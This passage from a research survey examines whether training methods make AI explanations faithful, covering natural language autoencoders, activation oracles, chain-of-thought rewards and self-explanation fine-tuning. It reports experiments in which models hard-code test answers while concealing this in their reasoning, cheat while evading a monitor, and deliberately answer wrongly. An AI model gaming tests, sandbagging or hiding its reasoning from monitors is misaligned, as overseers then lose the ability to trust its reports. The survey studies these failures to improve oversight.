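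| Warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end | Variance explained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False descriptions | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs scored almost the same, although one made roughly ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more truthful and the ordinary one considerably less truthful. The objective therefore permits true descriptions but does little to favour them. The reconstructor can still identify an activation from text that is false in a consistent way, just as two networks trained together could use "7a" to mean "5a". The experiment shows that a high score is compatible with almost entirely false text, although Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and NLAs for larger ones may do better.

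A verbaliser can also score well by summarising or copying the input. Anurin, whose work the same paper describes, found that one model's reconstructor could still use another model's explanations. The switch reduced accuracy by about as much as undoing 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of the score comes from sensible summaries of the preceding text. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that reads activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. Its longest quotations from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no explanation, accounted for 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full NLA.

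Explanations can therefore become less useful as training continues, even while the score improves. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score rose sharply during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method by which Qwen had solved a maths problem without writing out the steps, and they contained less information about a book's period.

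### Changing one claim at a time

An average score hides how much each claim contributes. To measure this, Dingeto took explanations from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. If $r(z)$ is the reconstruction score of the original text, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and $z'$ is the text with the claim changed, the claim's grounding is

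$$r(z) - r(z')$$

The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, meaning that changing them lowered the score by more than 0.05. With a threshold of 0.02, the share was 4.2%. Dingeto calls these figures lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed grounded claims at the same rate in the audit, the true share at the 0.05 threshold would still be below 8%.

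An ungrounded claim may be true, but the score isn't evidence for it. Claims may be ungrounded partly because the activation doesn't contain the details. Probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. A verbaliser that states details missing from the activation must be guessing, even when it is right. The score mostly reflected the subject, since it held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Rewarding the verbaliser for grounding didn't solve the problem, because it learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging sentences, without making individual claims better grounded.

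*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes a similar comparison. It changes one claim in an explanation, such as "trademark" to "copyright" in an explanation of a conversation about trademark compliance, and checks which version the reconstructor places closer to the real activation. Original explanations beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but they beat versions with one altered claim only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval for that figure (47 to 73%) includes chance.

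Geometry helps to explain why. The original reconstruction misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token turns it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is close enough for these angles, the new error is

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

which is an increase of only 0.06 degrees. That is also the average increase the study measured for versions with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact raised the error by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor therefore penalised a harmless change of wording about 30 times as much as a false statement in nearly the same words.

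The study treats the NLA's original explanations as true, which is a weakness because they often contain false claims. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two falsehoods, which would push the result towards chance. The study also found little sign of the kind of private codes Dingeto found in small synthetic experiments, because rewording by an outside model usually did hardly any damage. But joint training can produce such codes, and one of Dingeto's used a word that the model had not yet read at that point, so it could not have described anything in the activation.

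These failures fit Šekrst and Geld's distinction between picking out an activation and describing it, which they also illustrate with the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally, though only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the two kinds of claim separately. To check a claim about what an activation does, researchers could edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the most important claims, those about hidden goals or deception, are the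 hardest to check because there is no ground truth about them in a production model.

### Adding truth to the reward

One way to get truer explanations is to reward them directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final phase of training, in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave each explanation an accuracy score $s$ from 1 to 9. They added

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the reward, with $\beta$ chosen so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss on their other tests was that the NLA noticed artificially injected concepts less often.

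Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked badly because the explanations became vague. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy throughout avoided this error, but described the event only as academic, probably at a university, and related to Korean language or culture.

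Even the short version is limited by how the judge works. Opus compared claims with the text and its likely continuations, and was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. A false statement about what the model intends is therefore penalized as little as before. The repaired objective encourages accuracy about the input, but this has not yet been shown to carry over to claims about the model's reasoning.

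Another repair keeps reconstruction as the goal but measures it differently. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that explanations became more useful during standard training but also more confabulated, a worse result than the flat rate Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported. Its method, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for helping a network remove noise from the activation, rather than for leading to one accurate reconstruction. This credits more of the information in the explanation, and it sharply slowed the growth of false claims on three models while keeping the gains in usefulness. According to the paper, the richer reward still does not guarantee that claims are supported by the input text or that explanations are faithful to the model's mechanism.

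### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the tool that reads it. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the model during training. They try to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model's loss becomes

$$L_{\text{next token}} + w\,L_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The model thus learns to store these facts where a linear probe can detect them. No text passes between two networks, so they have no channel for a private code. Dingeto measures success with new probes, in case the model and the original classifiers have adapted to each other.

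In the synthetic experiments, the chosen facts became fully readable, and the model's predictions barely got worse. Descriptions from NLAs trained afterwards gave these facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared. Results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. New probes could detect whether any of 64 chosen words had occurred recently, with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with about 0.8 without RECAP. But only about 44% of the words mentioned in a new NLA's descriptions were really there, though this was far better than the 6% for an NLA on the ordinary model.

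RECAP is therefore more useful for checking explanations than for producing them. Dingeto imagined an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with the false one that harms the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. Probes on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while probes on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

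RECAP protects only the chosen facts, and the RECAP model had no advantage for other words. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts will matter, which gives up the NLA's main attraction. The classifiers have to keep running during later training, because otherwise readability fades within a few hundred steps. Covering 512 words instead of 64 also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Most importantly for faithfulness, RECAP makes it easier to verify what an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. Altering the activation that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

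### Activation oracles

Activation oracles put correct answers into the objective from the start. An oracle is a language model that receives an activation along with a question about it, such as which language the text is in. It learns from examples whose answers researchers already know. In one example, a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, and the question is how the assistant will engage the user. If $a$ is the known answer and $q$ is the question, training lowers

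$$-\log p(a \mid h, q)$$

A low loss means that the oracle gives the expected answers to questions like those in its training data. A probe's objective ensures much the same thing, but one oracle can answer many questions in words. The oracle can't achieve a low loss by using a code that only a partner network understands, because its output is compared with a fixed answer. But the expected answers usually come from the surrounding text, so the objective doesn't establish that the model uses the information, and it doesn't cover questions whose answers nobody knows.

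Oracles sometimes generalise beyond their training examples. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, they have recovered secrets that researchers trained into a model and that appear nowhere in the conversation. The paper also cites evidence that a language model can pass many tests of such tools when given only the conversation. The tools' descriptions also often contain information stored in the tools instead of in the other model.

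Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, starting from NLA verbalisers. These did better than oracles that started from an unmodified Claude model, but a simpler method, which first trains the oracle to reproduce the text before an activation, often did as well. Rewording a question could shift scores by 10 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also trust an oracle's answer less than an NLA's unprompted remark, because an oracle can make up an answer based on the question. When they asked one about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation, that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because the name is memorable.

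## Rewarding the chain of thought

Unlike NLAs and activation oracles, a chain of thought doesn't require training an extra model, because the model under study writes it before answering. It can also help produce the answer, which an explanation given afterward cannot do. Developers shape the chain of thought mainly through reinforcement learning, and whether this produces faithful reasoning depends on what the reward measures.

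Many researchers aim for monitorability rather than faithfulness. A chain of thought is faithful if it states what caused the answer. It is monitorable if a reader, usually another language model, can use it to predict or detect what the model does. Suppose a question comes with a hint that the answer is B. The model works out B without using the hint but writes "the hint says B, so I'll go with B". A reader can predict the answer from this text, even though it is wrong about the cause. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and notes that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

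Training can reward only correct answers, reward the disclosure of an influence, reward reasoning that carries information about the output, or push the model to reach its answers through the reasoning. Even complete success secures something different in each case:

| Aim of training | What success secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The answers are right | Everything about the reasoning text |
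| Disclosing an influence | The text cites the influence when the answer follows it | Whether the influence caused the answer |
| Information about the output | The text helps to predict the output | Why the model chose that output |
| Answers that depend on the reasoning | Changing the reasoning changes the answer | Whether the words state everything that mattered |

### Correct answers only

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. Earlier work reported that this training also makes reasoning more monitorable as a by-product. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested this on two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Versions of each were trained on maths, code, science, instruction following or a mixture, with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting.

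They then added hints to test questions and used a monitor to classify, from the reasoning, whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor classifies correctly, multiplied by the same share for uninfluenced answers. A monitor that is right on 80% of influenced answers and 75% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.6, and labeling answers by coin flip would score 0.25.

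The gain in monitorability, a by-product of training, depended on the training data. Within the first 300 training steps, the best gain averaged 0.17 for instruction following and only 0.06 for science. Over the next 500 steps, changes ranged from a gain of 0.09 for the full mixture to a loss of 0.04 for maths. Science training slightly lowered Qwen's score on science questions. When the researchers trained models on everything except instructions and then added a stage of instruction training, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.57 for DeepSeek. Scores on science, code and general questions tended to rise and fall together, so the gains transferred between subjects. But models that got better at a task didn't reliably become more monitorable on it.

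Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability tended to be higher when responses varied less and when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning. Since the hint is in the prompt, a model could do well on this test by attending closely to the prompt, even if its reasoning contributed little to its answer. The researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability".

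Attention is weak evidence about causes. The researchers got a more reassuring result when they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer followed. On most tasks, the more monitorable versions of Qwen followed the altered conclusion more faithfully, while the results for DeepSeek were mixed. This suggests that Qwen's answer depends on the last lines of its reasoning, but it isn't evidence that Qwen reached those lines for the reasons it gives.

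### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers often add a reward for brevity. This could lead models to leave out steps that an observer needs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models on competition maths with three methods. One cuts responses off at a fixed limit, another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises responses that miss it, and the third rewards correct responses for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. The experiments covered 15 combinations of model, method and length target.

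To measure what they call faithfulness, they used the approach of Mayne and colleagues, in which observers predict a model's answers to related questions. If observers are right with frequency $a_{\text{no}}$ without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

Like the original, this score measures predictive value, not whether the text states the real causes.

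The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mostly because training made the models give different answers to the same question more often, not because the reasoning left things out. This inconsistency limits the score that any explanation can reach. Suppose observers correctly predict 70% of answers without the reasoning. If the model always answers a question the same way, perfect reasoning could raise this to 100%, for a score of 1. If it gives its usual answer only 90% of the time, the best possible score is (0.9 − 0.7)/0.3, or 0.67.

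Across the settings, the change in score correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). In most settings where the score fell, lower consistency accounted for more than half of the loss. One method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. These results fit Xiong and colleagues' finding that monitorability increases as responses become less varied. In both studies, the score depends partly on how predictable the model is, which is separate from the content of the text.

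The largest drops in score were on a diabetes task. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a medium length target, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic ones and a quarter for normal ones. Its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but the score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. It isn't clear that the text became less faithful, because the score doesn't distinguish between two possibilities. Glucose may still be the main cause, with some added randomness, or the text may now omit a factor that helps decide the answer.

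Some of the loss did come from the text. When a related question led the model to a different answer, its original reasoning was slightly misleading before training and became 3 to 8 percentage points worse after it in 10 of the settings.

Monitorability held up better. Even when reasoning was up to 70% shorter, monitors could still tell when a user's views had swayed the answer, and no score fell by more than 0.08. Monitoring was harder on medical questions that came with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. Most losses there were 0.1 or less, but the tightest length target lowered every model's score by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62, partly because its reasoning more often mentioned the colleagues' opinion without giving it as a reason for the answer. Instead, it presented the opinion as agreeing with a conclusion it had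 reached on clinical grounds. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%.

### Rewarding disclosure

Fu and colleagues reward models for saying what influenced them. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts that are identical except that one adds an influence, such as a missing piece of evidence, a suggested answer, a request to answer wrongly on purpose or an incentive to deceive. For each pair they define a target, meaning an answer that follows the influence. One judge checks whether the final answer meets the target. Another sees only the reasoning, and checks whether it cites the influence as a reason and commits to the target. The reward is

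| | Reasoning cites the influence | Reasoning does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not follow it | −2 | 0 |

In one training example, John buys two dozen cookies and eats three, and the model must work out how many are left. In added text, the model is told that showing expertise incurs a penalty and is asked to give a deliberately wrong answer. A model that gives the correct answer, 21, and explains that it won't underperform gets 0. A model that gives the wrong answer, 20, and explains that it wants to avoid the penalty gets 4. Both explanations may be true, but the wrong answer gets the higher reward.

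The incentive is easy to work out in general. Suppose a model yields to the influence with probability $y$, discloses this with probability $d$ when it does, and never claims to have yielded when it hasn't. Its average reward is

$$y\,[4d - 2(1-d)] = y\,(6d - 2)$$

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always yields and always says so | 4 |
| Yields half the time and always says so | 2 |
| Always resists | 0 |
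| Always yields and never says so | −2 |

If a model sometimes yields, disclosing more often raises its reward, as intended. But once it discloses more than a third of the time, yielding more often also raises the reward. The first two models in the table are equally honest, but the one that is easier to sway gets twice the reward.

Training compares responses to the same prompt in groups of four. If two responses yield to the influence and say so, one yields silently and one resists, the average reward is 1.5. The response that resists scores below average, so training makes it less likely. The reward may therefore change the model's behaviour to fit its explanation. In about half of the pairs, the influence favours a wrong or dishonest answer, so a model could become less trustworthy as its explanations become more faithful.

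Suggested answers make up about a third of the pairs, and they cause a different problem because all of them are correct. In one example, a woman spends two thirds of her $150, and the user guesses that she has $50 left and asks the model to check. A model that does the sum itself, gets $50 and reports that the guess matches its result has met the target. But under the judge's instructions, checking a guess, or agreeing with it for independent reasons, doesn't count as citing it. This truthful response therefore gets −2, while a false claim to have relied on the guess would get +4.

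The training objective does little to prevent either effect. Its only other term is a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, for moving away from the original model. It doesn't reward accuracy, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that models keep their general accuracy. They don't report how often models yielded before and after training. Their main score would be a poor measure of this, because part of it is undefined for any question on which a model always yields.

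They also tested two methods without this incentive. Both use a copy of the original model that receives private guidance to describe the influence's role, including when the model rejects the influence or reaches the same answer independently. One method trains the model on the copy's responses, and the other uses the copy's predictions to correct the model's own reasoning.

All three methods transferred to 12 tasks from a separate benchmark, although these involved the same four types of influence. The average score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning, which raised Mistral Small 3.2's average from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100 with one monitor. The other two methods raised it to 65.3 and 57.2 with the same monitor. Scores on individual tasks sometimes differed widely between monitors. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-4B's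 score on deliberately wrong science answers fell from 79.8 to 23.8 with one monitor and rose from 87.1 to 99.0 with another, though both read the same reasoning.

It is also uncertain how often monitors detect answers that the influence caused. Suppose 80 of 100 answers match a hint when it is given, and 40 match when it isn't. If the hint caused exactly 40 of the 80 matches and the monitor flags 56 of the 80, the flagged answers could include all 40 that the hint caused or as few as 16. The true detection rate is then between 40% and 100%. Fu and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind and show that a standard score uses only the upper one. With the lower bound, scores still rose in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The researchers say such gains don't establish better faithfulness.

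### Rewarding information about the output

Fu and colleagues review research showing that pressure on the reasoning text can change what a model writes without changing what it does. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. They use no labels for good or bad behaviour and no monitor in training, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

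For each prompt, the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning and output. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after reasoning $k$, and $T_i$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens, the reward for pair $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{T_i}\left[\log p_{ii} - \log \frac{p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}\right]$$

The first term is higher when the output is likely given its own reasoning, and the second is higher when the output is also likely given the other reasoning the model wrote for that prompt. Suppose the output is one token and there are four pairs. If the output has a probability of 0.9 given its own reasoning and 0.1 given each of the other three pieces of reasoning, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If its probability is 0.9 given each of the four, the reward is zero.

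The formula doesn't measure why the model chose the output. Reasoning that only states "the answer is B" can score as well as a complete account of how the model reached its answer. If the model would answer B regardless of what it wrote, even a complete and true account earns no reward.

Anwar and colleagues add two refinements. They cap the reward for reasoning that is already informative, so that training concentrates on the worst cases. They also penalise changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages private codes like the earlier "7a" that give old words a new meaning. The penalty doesn't stop the model from writing different reasoning and behaving differently as a result. The researchers therefore distinguish revelation, in which the text exposes the same behaviour as before, from replacement, in which the text and the behaviour both change, and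 the objective does not favour either.

A coding experiment produced mostly replacement. The researchers first trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor, and then applied their method:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating solutions that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
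| Other solutions that the monitor wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

They combined reasoning from one version of the model with code from the other and found that most of the improvement came from new reasoning that the old version would also have turned into correct code. This result is good for safety, but it is only partly about explanations, since the trained model behaves differently from the one that needed explaining. The monitor still misses most of the remaining cheating.

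A second experiment tested whether the benefits of training transfer to other questions. Training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly had lowered the score another model gave its reasoning for completeness and readability, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. Training on related questions with the new objective recovered 56% of this small loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It also recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of exam questions and 24% on competition maths.

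Anwar and colleagues describe monitorability as weaker than complete faithfulness, but one of their tests comes closer to faithfulness by measuring whether the reasoning affects the answer. They stopped the reasoning at different points, let the model continue many times, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the model with shortened reasoning, the share of responses with at least one such passage rose from 37% to 42%. For a smaller model that received a misleading cue, it rose from 24% to 32%. Both changes are in the right direction, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely.

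According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training (2026) rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first would do on altered inputs. Reasoning that only announces "B" is less useful for this, because the answer to the altered question may be different. If the training succeeded, the reasoning would help predict the model's outputs on inputs like those in training. But Mayne and colleagues' control showed that an explanation written by a different model can have much of the same predictive value. Fu and colleagues report that Hase and Potts trained and tested only on questions with two possible answers.

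### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Jia and colleagues keep the reward for correct answers but change how the model learns from it. Information in a prompt can reach the answer directly or through the reasoning, and they want it to go through the reasoning. They list three properties that faithful reasoning needs. It should be sufficient, meaning that the text determines the answer; necessary, meaning that changing the text changes the answer; and complete, meaning that the prompt adds no information about the answer once we know the text. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it violates completeness.

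They tried four ways of discouraging the direct route from prompt to answer. One prevents the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the training program calculates updates to the model. Another blocks only the learning signal along that route, and a third disturbs the prompt's activations so that the model learns to rely on them less. The fourth, CoT Gradient, gave the most consistent results. It calculates outputs as usual but lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. With all four, the direct route is open again whenever the model is used, unlike in an architecture with an enforced bottleneck.

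In the first test, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four changes made it mention hints much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong. To check whether the mentions affected the answer, the researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. With ordinary training, the prompt's influence increasingly exceeded that of the reasoning. With three of the four changes, the reasoning had about as much influence as the prompt, or more. This comparison is better evidence for faithfulness than a monitor's success because it tests what the answer depends on.

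In the second test, Gemma models had to repair faulty code and could pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected results. All versions learned to do this, and only about 32% of the 4B model's solutions passed hidden tests. After ordinary training, the models almost never revealed the hard-coding in their reasoning, but with three of the four changes they often did. In a published example, the model lists supposed weaknesses in the code, announces a corrected version and then drafts the table of hard-coded answers. A monitor could catch the hard-coding from this draft, but the reasoning is still not fully faithful because it misleadingly presents the table as a correction.

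The strongest evidence of transfer comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which Jia and colleagues trained on maths problems without hints and then tested with wrong hints. CoT Gradient made the model no better at resisting hints than ordinary training did. But when the model trained with CoT Gradient followed a hint, its reasoning reflected this in about 90% of cases by the less strict of two measures. With ordinary training, the reasoning reflected the hint less often as training went on.

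Jia and colleagues also use measures that don't require planted hints, but describe them as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests. In one check, they compared a model that acknowledged the hint in 89% of the cases where the hint changed its answer with a model that did so in 54%. Most of their measures ranked the first model as more faithful, but one measure of necessity wrongly ranked the second higher.

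Even if training closed the direct route, the text could still be unfaithful. The activations at each reasoning token can carry information about the prompt that the written word doesn't express, so a hint could influence the answer without appearing in the text. The researchers partly guard against this by checking how well a separate model can predict the answer from the text alone. But text that allows a good prediction can still leave out the hint.

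*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, the study of driving models that requires written steps to be causal links, acknowledges a similar gap in its own training. Its objective enforces a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so reasoning that meets the condition may still be unfaithful.

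## Fine-tuning models to explain their own decisions

A model can also explain an answer after giving it, and developers can train it to do this better. Correct explanations to train on are hard to find because nobody knows the model's true reasons. Researchers therefore measure what affects the model's behaviour and train it to report what they found.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it. In a training example built from this result, the question is whether renaming the parameters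 would change the model's answer, and the target response is "Yes".

If $q$ is the question and $e$ is the measured result, training lowers

$$-\log p(e \mid q)$$

A low loss means that the model's reports agree with the measurements on questions like those in training. Here the measurement shows that the names affected the answer, but not how Gemma processed them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define their explanations as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation.

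### Naming the word that mattered

The simplest explanation of this kind is a single word. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* finds the target by blanking out each word of the input in turn. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to input $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the input without word $w$, the influence of the word is

$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

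For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the most influential word might be "hate". The study trained models to explain themselves in one of three styles: name the word, copy out the sentence with the word blanked out, or change the word so that the label flips ("I love waking up early"). To test an explanation, it made the corresponding edit and checked whether the model's answer changed. As a control, it trained other copies on the correct labels for the task instead of on explanations. These are the shares of explanations that passed for Tulu-2 13B, a version of Llama 2, on short social media posts:

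| | Name the word | Blank it out | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 11.0% | 30.3% |
| Trained on correct labels | 14.1% | 8.0% | 27.0% |
| Trained on explanations | 25.5% | 20.4% | 59.5% |

Training models to explain their decisions raised scores in 15 of the 18 combinations of model size, task and style. Training them on the task itself did not help.

The low scores in the first two columns are partly due to the test. In a sample of the training posts, blanking out even the most influential word changed only 30% of the model's answers. With two possible labels, blanking out any other single word could not have changed more, so 25.5% is close to the maximum. The measurement can also miss real causes. In the earlier example of "a dull, tedious film", blanking out either adjective alone changes little, so a less important word could become the target, and training would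 then teach the model to give a wrong explanation.

The training transferred to some new situations. A model trained to name words in social media posts improved by 7.2 percentage points on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points on news topics. The other two explanation styles transferred poorly between tasks, but training in one style often helped with the others, even though naming a word and rewriting a sentence look quite different. The model named different words for different tasks, such as "hate" and "not" for sentiment but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it had not just memorised a list.

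### A reward for mentioning what mattered

Free-form explanations need a different scoring method. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) scores them by inserting text into a question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. Suppose a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, the explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly".

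Their metric, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. If $n_{11}$ counts the cases where the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentioned it, $n_{00}$ those where neither happened, $n_{10}$ those with a change but no mention, and $n_{01}$ those with a mention but no change, then

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

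Suppose the insertion changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and the explanation mentions the insertion in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50. The score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/(50 × 50) = 0.6.

A correlation can't be computed from a single answer, so the reward for reinforcement learning is simpler. An explanation gets 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that the insertion changed the answer in half of the cases. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would therefore get an average reward of only 0.5.

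Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on two kinds of insertion, random words and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", raised their scores from near zero to 0.536 and 0.404 for random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 for opinions. The best score on kinds of question held out of training was 0.691. If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.664 means that in about 83% of cases, the explanation correctly reflects whether the insertion influenced the answer, by mentioning it or leaving it out.

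The researchers also trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. These models learned to detect the influence but still failed to mention it in their explanations. The two methods are hard to compare on opinions because the paper reports exactly the same scores for both, which may be an error.

A model that has learned a general rule about disclosing influences should apply it to new kinds of insertion. Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.178 on opinions. Cheah and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence of a general rule, but Qwen did not show the effect, and training on opinions did not transfer to random words in either model.

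They checked for two ways of gaming the reward. Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which suggests that the models learned to avoid irrelevant mentions by saying less. The models did not start copying more of the prompt. A third way remains possible because the program that detects mentions matches only forms of the inserted word. The explanation "The word 'secretly' made no difference" would therefore count as a mention and earn the full reward even when the word had changed the answer.

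### Reporting on the inside

Training targets can also come from measurements inside a model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to report what activates a given SAE feature, whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and what effect an activation swap would have. For example, a model might report whether "Paris is the capital of" would lead to "Italy" if part of the model received activations from the same sentence about Rome.

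They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict such results for Qwen3-8B. These are the shares of reports that were exactly right:

| Model making the report | Swapping activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues credit "an objective that enforces consistency between their output and their internal procedures". This version of the argument from the objective is too strong, because the objective compares reports only with the results of particular experiments. A correct report shows what happens when someone swaps an activation, but not which procedure produced the answer. The targets can also be wrong. On one automatic test, some trained models' descriptions of features scored higher than the descriptions the researchers had treated as correct.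 Li and colleagues say that reports need checking by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided some of this uncertainty by giving models the reasons themselves. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each option had five attributes $o_1$ to $o_5$, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character chose the option with the higher total

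$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i o_i$$

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were fine-tuned on 50 choices per character, without being shown the weights each character gave to different attributes. The weights behind the models' later choices correlated strongly with the intended ones (0.84 and 0.87). When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. They couldn't have relied on common sense, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the models' guesses before fine-tuning had almost no correlation with the weights.

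The researchers then trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to supply from general knowledge, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The training therefore improved reports about reasons that nobody had instilled. Even so, a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the weights unexplained.

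### Confessions

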